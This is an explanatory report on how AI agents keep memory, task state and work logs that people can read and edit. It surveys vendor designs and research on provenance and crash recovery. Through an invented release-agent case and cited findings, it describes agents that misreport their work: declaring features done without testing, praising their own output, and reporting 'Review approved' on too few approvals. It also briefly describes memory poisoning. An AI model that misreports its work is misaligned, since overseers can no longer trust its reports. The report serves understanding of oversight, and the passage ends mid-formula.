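# Agent memory and work logs that people can inspect and edit

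## What an agent keeps between sessions

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, in repeated steps, to complete a task. It may search files, run programs, send messages or change a booking. One run of an agent is called a session, and some tasks take many sessions. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) mentions a project in which the company's Claude models built a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, over roughly 2,000 sessions. The model retains nothing from one session to the next, so anything that carries over is kept in records outside the model, such as notes, plans, lists of finished steps and logs of commands.

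Many of these records are plain text, so a person can read and edit them. Nobody can do this in any comparable way with the billions of numbers inside a trained model. The operator (the person or organisation that runs an agent and answers for its work) can therefore supervise the agent in an apparently simple way, by reading its notes and correcting the ones that are wrong. How much control this gives depends on how the notes are produced and how they get back to the model.

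### Why each session starts from nothing

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output for a given input, and ordinary use does not change them. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory techniques, lists these static parameters as one reason models do not carry information forward. Another is the limited size of the context window, which Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, defines as the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model can use in one call, including both input and output. Beyond what it learned in training, a model has only the contents of that window to work with, and it loses them when the call ends.

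Even within a session, a model retains nothing from its previous step, so other software, called the harness, has to send it the history again. The harness runs the model's tool calls, supplies its context and records events. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents and defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model. A harness can be very small; the simplest of the eleven agents has about 100 lines of code.

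Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes how the harness of Codex, the company's coding agent, handles a user's request. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of what the agent may do without asking permission, any standing instructions from the user's files, and the request. The model then returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list a folder. For a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a final message.

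A long session can fill the context window. The harness usually handles this by compaction, replacing the accumulated history with a shorter version so that the same work can continue. Persistent memory, by contrast, is information outside the model that later sessions can read. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's research, the company makes the same distinction and also excludes from persistent memory changes to the model's weights and anything the model picks up within a single conversation.

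Each new session starts with a fresh context window. Unless the harness adds something from earlier sessions, the agent begins "with no memory of what came before", as an Anthropic blog post quoted by VentureBeat put it. This is a problem when tasks build on one another. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) cites a benchmark of interdependent tasks across several sessions, in which agents with an active memory completed over 80% of tasks and agents that relied only on a long context window completed roughly 45%.

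### Retrieval, work and writing

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, give a compact description of how memory connects one session to the next. Let M_t stand for the contents of memory after session t, with M_0 empty. Before session t begins, a retrieval step selects stored records that bear on the new request and places them in the agent's context:

c_t = r(M_{t-1}, request)

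The agent then works, with c_t in its context window next to the request. When it has finished, a writing step combines the old memory with what happened:

M_t = U(M_{t-1}, session t)

Many kinds of software can serve as r and U. In the simplest case r loads an entire file, but more often it searches for the records most similar to the request, largely to save tokens. In *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering*, Terranova, Ross and Birch (2025) asked several small models questions about very long conversations. For GPT-4o mini, the whole conversation took about 23,000 tokens per question, and the ten utterances most similar to the question took about 650. The short version did better on questions that combined several facts (an F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, of 32 against 20) and worse on questions that drew on general knowledge (49 against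 56). These models are old by now, but the trade-off comes from selecting only some of the records. A line can be in memory and still not affect a session because r did not select it.

Writing to memory is also selective. Du stresses that in a well-designed system, U not only appends lines but also summarises, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes. Each of these operations can lose information. In Du's example, an instruction never to call the production database directly survives the first round of summarising but has disappeared by the third. A harder problem, raised in Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), is that the agent has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the next task will be.

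The formula simplifies by putting all writing at the end of a session. Du's own version updates memory after every step, and Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude create, change and delete memory files as it works. An agent can also write to memory when no task is running. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a scheduled process called dreaming, which goes through past sessions and reorganises the stored memories. The operator can let it make changes automatically or review them first.

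An invented case makes the cycle concrete. A software company uses an agent to put new versions of its programs into service, a step that engineers call a deploy. Company policy requires two reviewers to approve each one. The agent's instruction file says only that it must obtain the required approvals; the number is in a staff handbook. During session 14 one of the two regular reviewers is on leave, and the release manager tells the agent that a single approval is enough until Monday. The agent finds one approval, deploys, and at the end of the session adds a line to its memory:

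> one reviewer suffices to approve a deploy

The line in M_14 has lost the manager's time limit, so a temporary permission now reads as a general rule.

Session 15 takes place the following Wednesday, when both reviewers are back at work. An engineer asks the agent to deploy a new version of the billing program. Retrieval selects the stored line because it resembles the request, so c_15 = r(M_14, request) contains that line. The model receives the request, the instruction file and the line, but not the manager's message, which was only in the context window of session 14. One reviewer has approved the billing change. The agent treats that as enough, deploys, and tells the engineer that the new version is live and that review was approved.

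The damage came from a true statement that lost a qualification when it was stored, and from how the agent then used it, not from an attack or a lie. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, describes the general pattern. A stored preference can silently set the defaults of a tool call, even though it came from an earlier situation and the agent rarely checks whether it is still current or applies to the new one. In the release agent, the stored line supplies a number that the instruction file didn't specify.

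The error can also reinforce itself. Session 15 ended in a successful deploy with one approval. That outcome goes into M_15 = U(M_14, session 15), where a summarising step may treat it as further evidence for the rule. Yang and colleagues leave retrieved memories out of the material for each new write so that old entries aren't copied into new ones. But that material still includes the agent's messages and tool calls, which are influenced by whatever the agent retrieved. Du describes this as a feedback loop in which one bad write can affect many later steps.

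The two formulas also show what an edit can change. If the release manager had corrected the line before session 15, the correction would have changed M_14. It would have affected the agent's behavior only if retrieval selected the corrected line and the model acted on it. A correction on Thursday would not have affected the billing program, which was already live.

### Who writes which record

The line about reviewers is one of several kinds of text that the release agent leaves behind or uses. They can look alike, and several may be in the same folder, but they have different authors, and readers have different reasons to believe them.

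| Record | Who writes it | Release agent, session 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | People: the operator or the people who maintain a project | "Obtain the required approvals before every deploy" |
| Persistent memory | The agent, or an automatic process that goes through its past sessions | "one reviewer suffices to approve a deploy" |
| Task state | Usually the agent; some harnesses save it themselves | Tests passed, approval checked, next step: deploy |
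| Execution log | The harness | Approval query returned 1; deploy command succeeded |
| Rationale | The agent | "One approval is present, which is sufficient" |
| Self-report | The agent | "The new billing version is live. Review approved." |

The boundary between instructions and memory failed in session 15. *Agent memory*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), distinguishes conventions that a project's maintainers have approved from things an agent inferred during a task. It warns that storing the two without a clear distinction can give an agent's observation more authority than it should have. Once both are in the context window, they are simply text. Text becomes an instruction when a person with the right to decide adopts it, whoever typed it. For example, Anthropic's guide for scientists recommends drafting the project brief with Claude, and the result still counts as the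 researcher's brief.

Task state is the record of a task in progress: the plan, the finished steps and the next ones. AAIF distinguishes task state, which exists so that the current job can resume after an interruption, from memory, which exists to influence later work. Files often serve both purposes. The progress file in Anthropic's guide records the project's current status and lists failed approaches so that later sessions do not repeat them.

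The execution log, the list of tool calls and their results, is the only record in the table that the agent never writes. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the harness writes each event to an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. (Anthropic calls this log a "session", but this report uses the word differently.) The log is stored outside the context window, so it keeps events that compaction removes from the model's input. In the release agent's case, the log would include the approval count of 1 but not the agent's reason for thinking that 1 was enough.

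A reader has to look for the reason in the rationale, which the agent writes. The self-report, usually the agent's final message, gives a quick account of the result. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has changed on someone's machine, yet every turn ends with a message to the user. That message can describe the work incorrectly. The task state, execution log, rationales and self-report together make up the work log of a task.

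### The argument for control through records

The idea that people can govern an agent by reading and editing such records is attractive, and it is easy to accept it because the files are so plainly there. Spelled out, it needs six premises. People control an agent through its records if:

1. the records show what the agent holds, so that nothing which carries over between sessions is missing from them;
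2. readers find what is wrong in the records;
3. edits to the records change the agent's behaviour;
4. the agent's reports of what it did, and the reasons it gives, are true;
5. outsiders cannot corrupt the records;
6. content that people have withdrawn stops having an effect.

Each of the first three depends on the one before it. The release manager can fix the rule about reviewers only if the line is in a file the manager can open, the manager notices that it is wrong, and the agent behaves differently after the correction. If each step succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, only about 73% of errors would be corrected in the agent's behavior.

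The fourth premise matters to the extent that people rely on the agent's own account. An operator who checks the execution log after every deploy doesn't need that account, at least to find out what happened. But few people will check the log that often for an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls per session. The engineer in session 15, for example, read "Review approved" and had no reason to look further.

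The fifth and sixth premises concern content that should not be in the agent's memory. The line about reviewers could have come from a stranger's comment on a code change that the agent read in passing, rather than from the manager's message. Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile content into an agent's memory so that it affects later sessions. As for withdrawal, the manager's permission continued to have an effect after it ended on Monday. Even deleting the line on Tuesday might not have ended that effect. AAIF observes that removing an original record accomplishes little if its content remains in a summary, a profile or an index.

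For rules that software can check, a harness that blocks forbidden actions is a better safeguard than a memory people can inspect and edit. A deploy tool that rejected any request with fewer than two approvals would have stopped the agent in session 15, whatever its memory contained. But agents keep memories mostly for things that are hard to turn into a check, such as why the last database change failed or which customers need a warning before an update. For these, people can only govern the text of the memory itself.

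Research has covered the six premises unevenly. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 269 deal with retrieving stored state, 88 with auditing how an agent used it, 66 with forgetting, and 27 with rollback, which means reversing decisions based on a bad record. Gaps in their search are unlikely to explain the imbalance, since most of the search rounds targeted the smaller topics. None of the works reports how often recovery from corrupted memory succeeds or what resources it takes.

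## Long-term memory that people can open and edit

A memory system could have stored the release agent's faulty line, "one reviewer suffices to approve a deploy", as a sentence in a text file, part of a block of text included in every prompt, an entry in a database, or a connection in a graph. The format determines what the release manager sees when they open the memory, how they correct the line, and whether they can trace it to the conversation in session 14 that produced it.

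### Text files

Anthropic's memory tool, for developers who build their own agents on Claude, works with a folder of files and six commands: view, create, replace a piece of text, insert a line, delete and rename. In session 14 the agent might have issued an insert command with the path /memories/deploys.md and the line about reviewers. Claude only requests the change, and the developer's application carries it out on the developer's chosen storage and returns the result as text. The release manager's access to the memory therefore depends on the developer. If the application keeps ordinary files, the manager can open deploys.md and fix the line. If it keeps encrypted entries in a cloud database, someone first has to build a page that displays them. When Claude asks to create a file that already exists, Anthropic's reference behaviour is to return an error, but Anthropic also accepts applications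 that overwrite the file, replacing the old text.

For this tool, Anthropic adds an instruction to the system prompt (the standing text that precedes a conversation) that the agent should view the memory folder before doing anything else. The agent gets a list of file names and sizes, then chooses which files to open based on what looks relevant. File names influence that choice, so the same line in a file called notes-3.txt might have gone unread.

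In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, people write instructions in files named CLAUDE.md, and Claude writes its own notes, called auto memory, in separate files. There are four types of note: facts about the user, feedback such as corrections, the state of the project, and pointers to outside information. Each note has its own file, and an index named MEMORY.md lists them. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads the main CLAUDE.md files in full but only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first. Claude opens individual notes when it needs them. A person can type /memory to list the files, then read, change or delete any of them in an ordinary editor.

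Anthropic notes that auto memory stays on one machine. If the manager and the engineer each run the agent on their own laptop, neither the bad line nor the manager's correction reaches the engineer. Teams share a project's CLAUDE.md through version control, so it reaches both people.

Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, has much less room for memory. The company's *Persistent Memory* describes two files, one for the agent's notes (2,200 characters, typically 8 to 15 entries) and one for facts about the user (1,375 characters). The harness copies both into the system prompt when a session starts and doesn't update that copy until the next session. If the release manager corrected the line during session 15, the file on disk would be right, but the agent would still have the old version in its prompt. This delay can last for weeks on messaging platforms such as Telegram, where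 a single session can run that long.

Hermes also has an approval setting, off by default, that keeps anything from entering memory until a person agrees. With it on, the release manager would have seen "one reviewer suffices to approve a deploy" soon after granting the exception, when the missing "until Monday" was easiest to notice. The agent itself can add an entry, patch part of one or remove one. Nous Research dropped an earlier replace command because models used it to swap a phrase and wiped out the other facts in the entry.

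OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has an optional memory laid out similarly to Claude Code's. A short index goes into the system prompt, and the agent opens longer daily logs when the index refers to them. A team can commit the memory folder to its shared project so everyone's agent starts with the same notes.

These products handle a full memory differently. Claude Code loads its index only up to a limit, so it leaves out the end, where new entries often go. OpenHands limits its indexes to about 6,000 characters in total. It leaves out whole lines from the top, where the oldest content is, and includes a notice that it has done so. In both cases, a person who opens the file sees lines that the agent did not receive. Hermes rejects a new entry until the agent has shortened or removed others. This avoids silent loss, but the agent may drop a phrase like "until Monday" when it condenses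 its notes to make room.

### Guesses that read like rules

The release agent's guess could be mistaken for policy because its wording doesn't show that the agent inferred it from a single exception. The guess also filled a gap in the real instruction instead of contradicting it, so a person comparing the two would see no conflict.

Keeping instructions and inferences in separate files helps a human reader more than it helps the model. Claude Code loads both CLAUDE.md and the auto memory index at the start of every conversation, and Anthropic describes both as context that Claude tries to follow but isn't guaranteed to. The files also don't fully separate the user's instructions from the agent's notes, because when a user asks Claude Code to remember something, Claude saves it in auto memory unless the user specifically asks for CLAUDE.md. For example, if a manager types "remember that deploys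 need two reviewers", Claude saves that firm rule among its own notes.

OpenHands wraps the memory in a label for untrusted content and tells the agent to treat the contents as unverified hints, never as authoritative instructions. Instructions go in a separate file, AGENTS.md. The main reason is security, since anyone with access to a project can edit its memory files, but the label is also useful when a memory is wrong by mistake. If a release agent had treated the line about reviewers as a hint, it would have had a reason to look up the number in the staff handbook. OpenHands does not report how often models heed the label.

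### Memory blocks

MemGPT, a 2023 research system, treated the context window somewhat like a computer's main memory, with the model moving text in and out of it. Its developers later founded Letta, whose *Memory blocks (core memory)* describes one part of the design, sections of text that are always in the agent's context. Each block has a description and a size limit, 5,000 characters in Letta's example. If the line about reviewers were in such a block, the agent would have it without needing to retrieve it, but the line would also take up space in the prompt for tasks unrelated to deploys.

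Letta stored these blocks in a database, where developers could edit them directly or make them read-only for the agent. A read-only block would have been a good place for the two-reviewer rule, though the agent could still have written a line in another block that contradicted it.

According to Letta's *MemFS*, all Letta agents now keep their memory as text files in a repository managed by git, a version control program. Files at the top level enter the system prompt on every turn, as blocks did. Folders with their own index stay out of the prompt until the agent opens them.

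### Extracted facts and linked notes

Mem0, a company that sells a memory service for agents, stores short statements instead of documents. A language model extracts facts from each conversation. Software then converts each fact into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, so a later search can find the fact even if the wording differs.

Until April 2026, Mem0 used a second model call to compare each new fact with similar old ones and decide whether to add, update or delete. *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains why the company stopped doing this. Updates sometimes erased key information, and deletions sometimes removed facts that mattered later. In its example, a user moves from New York to San Francisco, and the system needs the New York address to make sense of a later mention of "your old neighborhood". The new version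 makes one model call, which can only add facts.

Suppose the release manager tells the agent on Wednesday that deploys need two approvals again. Mem0 would store this next to the old line and rely on its ranking to put the current fact first. Anyone who opened the memory would find two contradictory entries, and the agent might receive both. Mem0's own results suggest that it often handles contradictions badly. On BEAM, a benchmark of very long conversations, it scored 35.7 out of 100 for resolving contradictions at 1 million tokens, the lowest of ten categories, and 32.5 at 10 million. It did better on questions about updated knowledge, scoring 65 at 1 million tokens and 75 at 10 million.

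The April version also stores facts that come from the agent, such as a confirmation that it has booked a flight, and gives them "equal weight". This fills a gap in the old version, which often ignored what the agent had said or done. But it would also store the release agent's "Review approved" with the same weight as the manager's statements.

A-MEM, a research design that Wujiang Xu and colleagues published in 2025, keeps each memory as a note with keywords, tags and a short description, all written by a model, and links it to related notes. Adding a note can lead the model to rewrite the descriptions and tags of related notes. People can read the notes easily, but correcting a mistake is harder because by the time the manager finds the incorrect line about reviewers, it may have influenced the descriptions of several other notes about deploys.

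### Graphs with dates

Zep, another vendor, builds a graph with an open-source engine, Graphiti. Zep (2026) describes three kinds of content in the graph. Episodes are the source messages and documents, which the system keeps word for word. Entities are the people and things that a language model finds in the episodes. Facts are dated connections between entities.

The manager's message in session 14 would become an episode, from which the model would extract a fact about approvals. Zep's *Facts* lists four timestamps for each fact: when Zep created it, when Zep marked it as superseded, when it became true in the world and when it stopped being true. Zep infers the last two from the wording and date of the source. If it interprets "until Monday" correctly, it records an end date and includes it with the fact in the text it prepares for the agent. On Wednesday, that text would show that the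 permission had expired. If the model overlooks the phrase, the fact has no end date and looks as permanent as the line in a text file. Zep cautions that the dates don't establish that a fact is true.

New information can also make an old fact out of date. When a user who loved one brand of shoes complains that they broke and names another brand, Zep tries to mark the old preference as no longer valid and adds the new one. The old fact stays in the graph. Developers can also update or delete a single connection in the graph by hand, using commands described in Zep's *Manually Updating the Graph* and *Deleting Data from the Graph*. These commands need the connection's identifier, so a release manager who doesn't program would probably need a tool that someone else has built.

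### Where a line came from, and what it replaced

A manager who finds a suspicious line in an agent's memory may want to know where it came from before changing it, and to restore the old wording if the change proves wrong. The products differ more on these two points than on how easily someone can open the memory.

| System | What leads back to session 14 | What happens to the old wording |
|---|---|---|
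| Anthropic's memory tool | Nothing, unless the developer adds it | Gone, unless the developer keeps copies |
| Claude Code's auto memory | The date of the last write, and the session transcript while it exists | Gone, unless someone keeps backups |
| Hermes Agent | A search through stored conversations | Hermes displays it when a person approves a change |
| Letta's MemFS | The message attached to each change | Stays in the git history |
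| Anthropic's hosted memory stores | The session that wrote each version | Stays for 30 days, sometimes longer |
| Mem0's hosted service | The conversation behind each change | Stays in the memory's history |
| Zep | Links to every source message | A superseded fact stays, with an end date |

An ordinary file contains only its current text, but version control also keeps a record of each change. With git, the release manager could see that the line first appeared at the end of session 14, compare the file before and after, and restore the earlier version. Letta also has its agents attach a message to every change. The agent may not give a reason in that message, and a message such as "Record approval rule for deploys" would have made the mistake look more official.

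Anthropic has built similar functions for agents that run on its service. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that every change to a stored memory creates a new version, which later edits don't alter, and that the service records which session wrote it. The manager could trace the line to session 14, and from there find the log with the original message containing "until Monday". The service keeps versions for 30 days, and keeps recent versions of a memory still in use for longer. It has no restore command, so someone has to fetch the old version and write its text back. A person can also remove sensitive text from an old version and keep the record of the change.

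The link to the source works only as long as the source exists. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps memory files until someone removes them, so the line about reviewers can outlast the only record of what the manager wrote.

Zep keeps the most detailed links, attaching each fact to every episode that produced, repeated or ended it. The company argues that a single pointer to a source isn't enough when a model writes the facts, because one fact can combine several sources, two entries for the same person can merge, and later messages can confirm or contradict existing facts. In its example, a patient's penicillin allergy comes from a hospital record, a laboratory report and the patient's own chat message, and a doctor would want to know which sources support it. The links show where a fact came from, but Zep says they don't guarantee that it is correct.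 In the release agent's case, they would lead to a true message, and a reader would have to notice that the extracted fact had left out half of it.

### What systems lose when they overwrite

Zhu and Wu (2026) argue in *Agent Zero Memory* that most current designs discard too much to allow checks like these. They work at Zero Labs and propose a rival system, so their account of competitors calls for some caution. They object that when a new value replaces an old one, nobody can tell afterwards that there was a correction, or what it corrected. They also object to discarding sources. Memobase, a system that keeps a profile of each user, deletes the original messages after processing them, so a fact that the model extracted wrongly can no longer be checked against them. Mastra's memory keeps a running log in the agent's context and periodically rewrites it, which removes superseded observations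 and leaves no trail from the remaining ones to their sources. Supermemory records that one memory updates another, but a model infers those links, and a wrong one can corrupt the sequence without anyone noticing.

Zhu and Wu say Zep is the existing design closest to their view, because it marks facts as invalid instead of deleting them. They object to its cost, citing an "independent evaluation" in which Zep used over 600,000 tokens to process one long conversation. That evaluation comes from Mem0, a Zep competitor. Zep says it has since cut the cost of building its graphs by 40%.

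The paper describes Mem0 as overwriting and deleting facts and losing the history, but Mem0 stopped doing this in April 2026. Mem0 also offers a history for each memory that includes the old text, the new text and the conversation behind the change. The paper's comparison lists Mem0 at 92.5% on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. Mem0 reports that same score for the new version.

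Agent Zero Memory keeps the raw sources and adds new events without replacing old ones. Each stored item x comes with a record of its provenance, meaning where it came from:

π(x) = ⟨origin, creation time, pointer to evidence⟩

When the system answers a question, it may cite only items that the model opened during its search, and each claim in the answer must have at least one cited item that supports it. Otherwise the system should decline to answer. Zhu and Wu conclude that this design makes fabrication structurally impossible, but software can enforce only the first condition, by checking which items the model opened. The second depends on the model's judgement of whether an item supports a claim. Neither condition protects against an incorrect item. The release agent could open "one reviewer suffices to approve a deploy", cite it correctly and still be wrong.

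The system correctly answered 95.6% of the 500 questions in LongMemEval, another memory benchmark. That is 0.73 points above Mastra, or about four questions. The result comes from a single run, and the rival scores come from other people's test setups. Zhu and Wu haven't yet tested removing one part of the memory at a time, so it isn't clear whether keeping superseded facts helps. Mem0's score on the same benchmark rose from 67.8 to 94.4 when it stopped overwriting, but it changed its search method in the same release. For now, the better reason to keep old facts and sources is that people need them to check and undo changes.

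### Plain files or a database

Letta and Mem0, both vendors, disagree about how agents should store memory. Letta argues that files are simple and universal, and that people and agents already know the tools for working with them. An agent can search its memory with ordinary commands, or write a short program to reorganise hundreds of notes. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* adds that developers can export files and manage them independently. Even Mem0 concedes that someone debugging an agent can open a text file and find the exact line behind a strange answer, which is hard to do in a database of embeddings.

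Mem0's *Your AI Agent's Memory Is Just a File?* (2026) argues the opposite by comparing agent memory to business computing in the 1960s. Companies kept records in flat files, and as they grew, copies stopped matching, programs overwrote each other's changes, and each new question needed a new program. Relational databases solved those problems. Mem0 recommends files for up to about 200 stable memories with one user and one agent, and a dedicated system for more than 500 memories or for several users.

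The argument about scale is weaker than it looks, because some agents limit how much memory they load. Mem0 estimates that loading a memory file takes 15,000 tokens for 500 memories and over 300,000 for 10,000, while selective search takes about 2,000 whatever the total. But Claude Code and Letta load an index or a few top-level files and leave the rest on disk, and Hermes never loads more than about 1,300 tokens. Mem0's own benchmark results also show its retrieval using nearly 7,000 tokens per question. Mem0 understates its own case when it gives $3 as the daily cost of loading 100,000 tokens for each of 10,000 queries at $3 per million tokens. The correct figure is $3,000. When Claude Code cuts off a long memory file, the harness returns an error with an instruction for Claude to shorten the index. A user could easily miss this error, but Mem0 is wrong to say there is none.

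Scale is a problem for databases too. Mem0's overall score on BEAM fell from 64.1 at 1 million tokens to 48.6 at 10 million, where many stored passages resemble one another. Mem0 also lists the inability to forget as a weakness of files, but its own decay function only lowers the rank of memories that nobody has used lately. That function is off by default, and Mem0 says it never excludes a memory from the results, so a search could still return the expired permission.

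Mem0's point about simultaneous writers is stronger. If two release agents open deploys.md at the same time and each adds a line and saves the file, the second save erases the first agent's line. Nous Research warns users against letting two agents write to one memory, because the memory ends up in a state that nobody intended. Letta protects against this by giving each writer a separate working copy and merging the copies through git. Anthropic's hosted stores can make an update conditional on a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. If the file has changed since the writer read it, the hashes differ, and the writer has to read it again before saving.

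These methods protect the text but can miss contradictions in meaning. One agent might add "one reviewer suffices" to deploys.md while another adds "every deploy needs two approvals" to policy.md. Git would merge both without reporting a conflict because the changes are in different files. Mem0's store would similarly end up with two incompatible facts.

Databases have an advantage in search, but it may be smaller than Mem0 suggests. A request to "ship the new billing version" shares no important word with the line about reviewers, so a search for exact words could miss it, and a search by meaning would probably find it. Zhu and Wu measured the difference within their own system. It answered 95.2% of the LongMemEval questions with both kinds of search, 94.0% with embeddings alone, and 93.6% with only a plain text search like the one programmers use on files. (Both restricted versions scored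 below Mastra's 94.87% in their table, although they write that each beat the strongest rival.) The model could search repeatedly and try different words, which probably made up for much of what a single text search would miss. The test ran on memories that a model had already organised into events and entries, so it is weaker evidence about a folder of loose notes. Letta offers search by meaning as an add-on to its standard file memory.

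The line caused damage because the release agent found it, so better search wouldn't have helped. The manager wants to find and correct every copy of the line, and a plain search for the word "reviewer" is quick and gives results that are easy to check.

Who can read or edit a memory depends on what the system can attach permissions to. Mem0 separates memories by user, session and agent. Anthropic attaches permissions to a whole store, so a company can give every agent read-only access to its policies and let each agent write to a store of its own. Letta's *Shared memory* describes repositories that an organisation owns and several agents can use. A company with a read-only policy store could put the "two reviewers" line there, where no agent could change it. But an agent could still write a contradictory line to its own store and then read both.

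Zep lets developers set conditions on the sources of individual facts. A developer labels each source once, for instance as verified or unverified, and every fact from that source carries the label. If a fact has several sources, the developer chooses whether one verified source is enough or whether all of them must be verified. For a drug allergy, Zep recommends acting on a single unverified report, because missing a real allergy is worse than acting on a false report. For a patient's consent to an operation, every source should be verified. Permission to deploy resembles consent. A release agent that accepted approval rules only from sources labelled as official policy would have ignored a fact from a passing chat message and had to look for the number in the handbook.

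## Task state and work logs

An agent needs its task state as well as its memory to continue a long job in a new session. After a failure, people often need the execution log too, so they can check the agent's notes against what happened.

### Handing a task to the next session

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes a method for building software over many sessions. An independent summary with the same title lists the failures that prompted it. Some agents tried to build everything at once, ran out of context halfway and left broken code with no explanation. Others found a partly built program and declared it finished, or marked features as complete without testing them end to end.

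In Anthropic's method, the first session creates files for later ones: a progress file, a list of features in JSON (a structured data format), and a script that starts the program. *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, a set of bilingual notes on the method, says the list has more than 200 entries. Each later session reads the progress file and the git history, builds one feature, and tests it in a browser. The agent then saves a snapshot of the code in git with a message and updates the feature's "passes" field, the only part of the list it may edit. According to AI Engineer, a conference for developers, Anthropic's team preferred JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite it. A person can quickly count the unfinished features, though each "passes" value is the agent's own claim.

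Suppose the release agent has to put version 4.2 of the billing program into service in four regions, one at a time, and email each region's customers afterwards. Partway through session 31, the harness crashes. The agent's progress file contains this:

```
TASK   Billing 4.2 to four regions, one at a time.
       After each deploy: run checks, then email customers.
DONE   North: deployed, checked, email sent (commit a41f)
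       East:  deployed, checked, email sent (commit c09e)
NOW    South: deployed, checked, sending email
NEXT   West
AVOID  Price import during a deploy. It locked invoices in East.
```

Session 32 starts with a fresh context window, so the agent opens this file first. It compares the two commits with the settings now in use in North and East, reruns the checks there and makes no changes to either region. The file's last line keeps the agent from repeating the mistake with the price import.

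South is harder because the agent wrote "sending email" just before issuing the command, and the crash came before it could write down the result. The file would look the same whether or not the email went out. Thousands of customers may get the email twice if the agent sends it again, but customers in South may never hear about the change if it moves on to West. The agent should check the mail service's records to see what was sent before doing either.

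*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem with restored agents, which can repeat actions they have already carried out, including payments. Ordinary software avoids duplicates by attaching a unique key to each request, so the receiving service can ignore a second copy. But a restarted agent writes the request again, perhaps in different words, so a key computed from the text may not match the first one. A key based on the step, such as "billing 4.2, South, email", would probably work better if the harness assigned it.

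Anthropic's hosted service keeps its event log outside the harness, so after a crash Anthropic can start a new harness that fetches the log and resumes from the last event. In the example, the log would contain an email command with no result, so the agent in session 32 would know exactly what to check. The agent can also go back to the events just before a particular moment.

Resuming a task can bring back the mistake that made it fail. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the first error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. A separate Claude instance judged each run, so the exact counts are uncertain. But the pattern fits the release agent, because restarting session 15 from its beginning would have put the same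 line about reviewers back into the context.

Some of these handover files exist only to compensate for weaknesses in particular models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as its context window filled. Compaction did not fully solve this, so the harness cleared the window and started a fresh agent with a structured handover. A later harness divided the work among three agents that communicated through files. One wrote a specification and another built the program in stages. The third tested it, because agents tended to praise their own work. Before each stage, the builder and the tester agreed in writing on what would count as finished. One stage had 27 criteria.

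Anthropic dropped the resets when Claude Opus 4.5 no longer ended its work early, and dropped the stages with Opus 4.6. Both models are now old, and newer ones may need fewer written handovers. Fewer handovers save time and money but can leave people with less to read. A list of 27 agreed criteria helps a person check the work even if the agent doesn't need it. An operator who wants such records may have to ask for them.

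### What an execution log contains

A basic log lists each tool call, its inputs, its result and the time. This is enough to show that the release agent deployed the billing program, but not which rule allowed it or what the agent had read. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for each action. Here they are for the deploy in session 15:

| Field | What it records | Session 15 |
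|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool call that the model proposed | Deploy the new billing version |
| Policy evaluation | Automatic rules that checked it, and their verdicts | Allowed; no rule counted approvals |
| Human approval | Who approved, when, and what they saw | One reviewer |
| Execution | The exact command that ran | The deploy command and its settings |
| Effects | The result or error, and what changed | New version live |
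| Context provenance | Sources the agent used, with their hashes, and the environment | The memory file containing the line about reviewers; live system |
| Code provenance | Versions of the agent and its tools | The versions in use that Wednesday |
| Delegation provenance | Any other agent that requested the action, and the authority it passed on | None |

The context field would matter most here because it connects the deploy to the memory file. But a hash identifies a text and can't reproduce it. If the manager has since overwritten the file and nobody kept the old version, the hash in the log matches no surviving file.

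Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated attack, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the one event in which a particular safety rule had checked an action. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, while a search of the structured field returned only the right one. They wrote the scenario and the queries, so an investigator with a real incident may see a smaller difference. The recorder added about 48 microseconds per event, which is negligible next to a typical tool call.

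It matters that the harness writes this log, because an agent describing its own work can leave out a failed command or misremember an input. The harness copies each call as it passes through. This copy is independent of the agent only if the agent can't change the log or the software that writes it. The harness can also have faults. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs of 58 runs of one system and found that in 26 of them, a content filter at the model provider had stopped the lead agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A log therefore needs to identify which component produced each message, or a reader may blame the agent for text the harness produced.

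An accurate log can still be incomplete. Bindschaedler and colleagues say they don't promise a complete log, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry. They also leave the model's reasoning out of the log, partly because it varies between models and raises privacy concerns. The "intent" they record is a proposed command, so it doesn't explain why the agent proposed it.

### Checkpoints, traces and reasoning records

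Vispute and Kadam, who work on cloud infrastructure at Oracle, also want to record why an agent acted as it did. Their paper, *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), distinguishes three kinds of record by what people can do with them.

A checkpoint is a snapshot from which software can resume a task. After step k it contains

S_k = (M_k, C_k, T_k)

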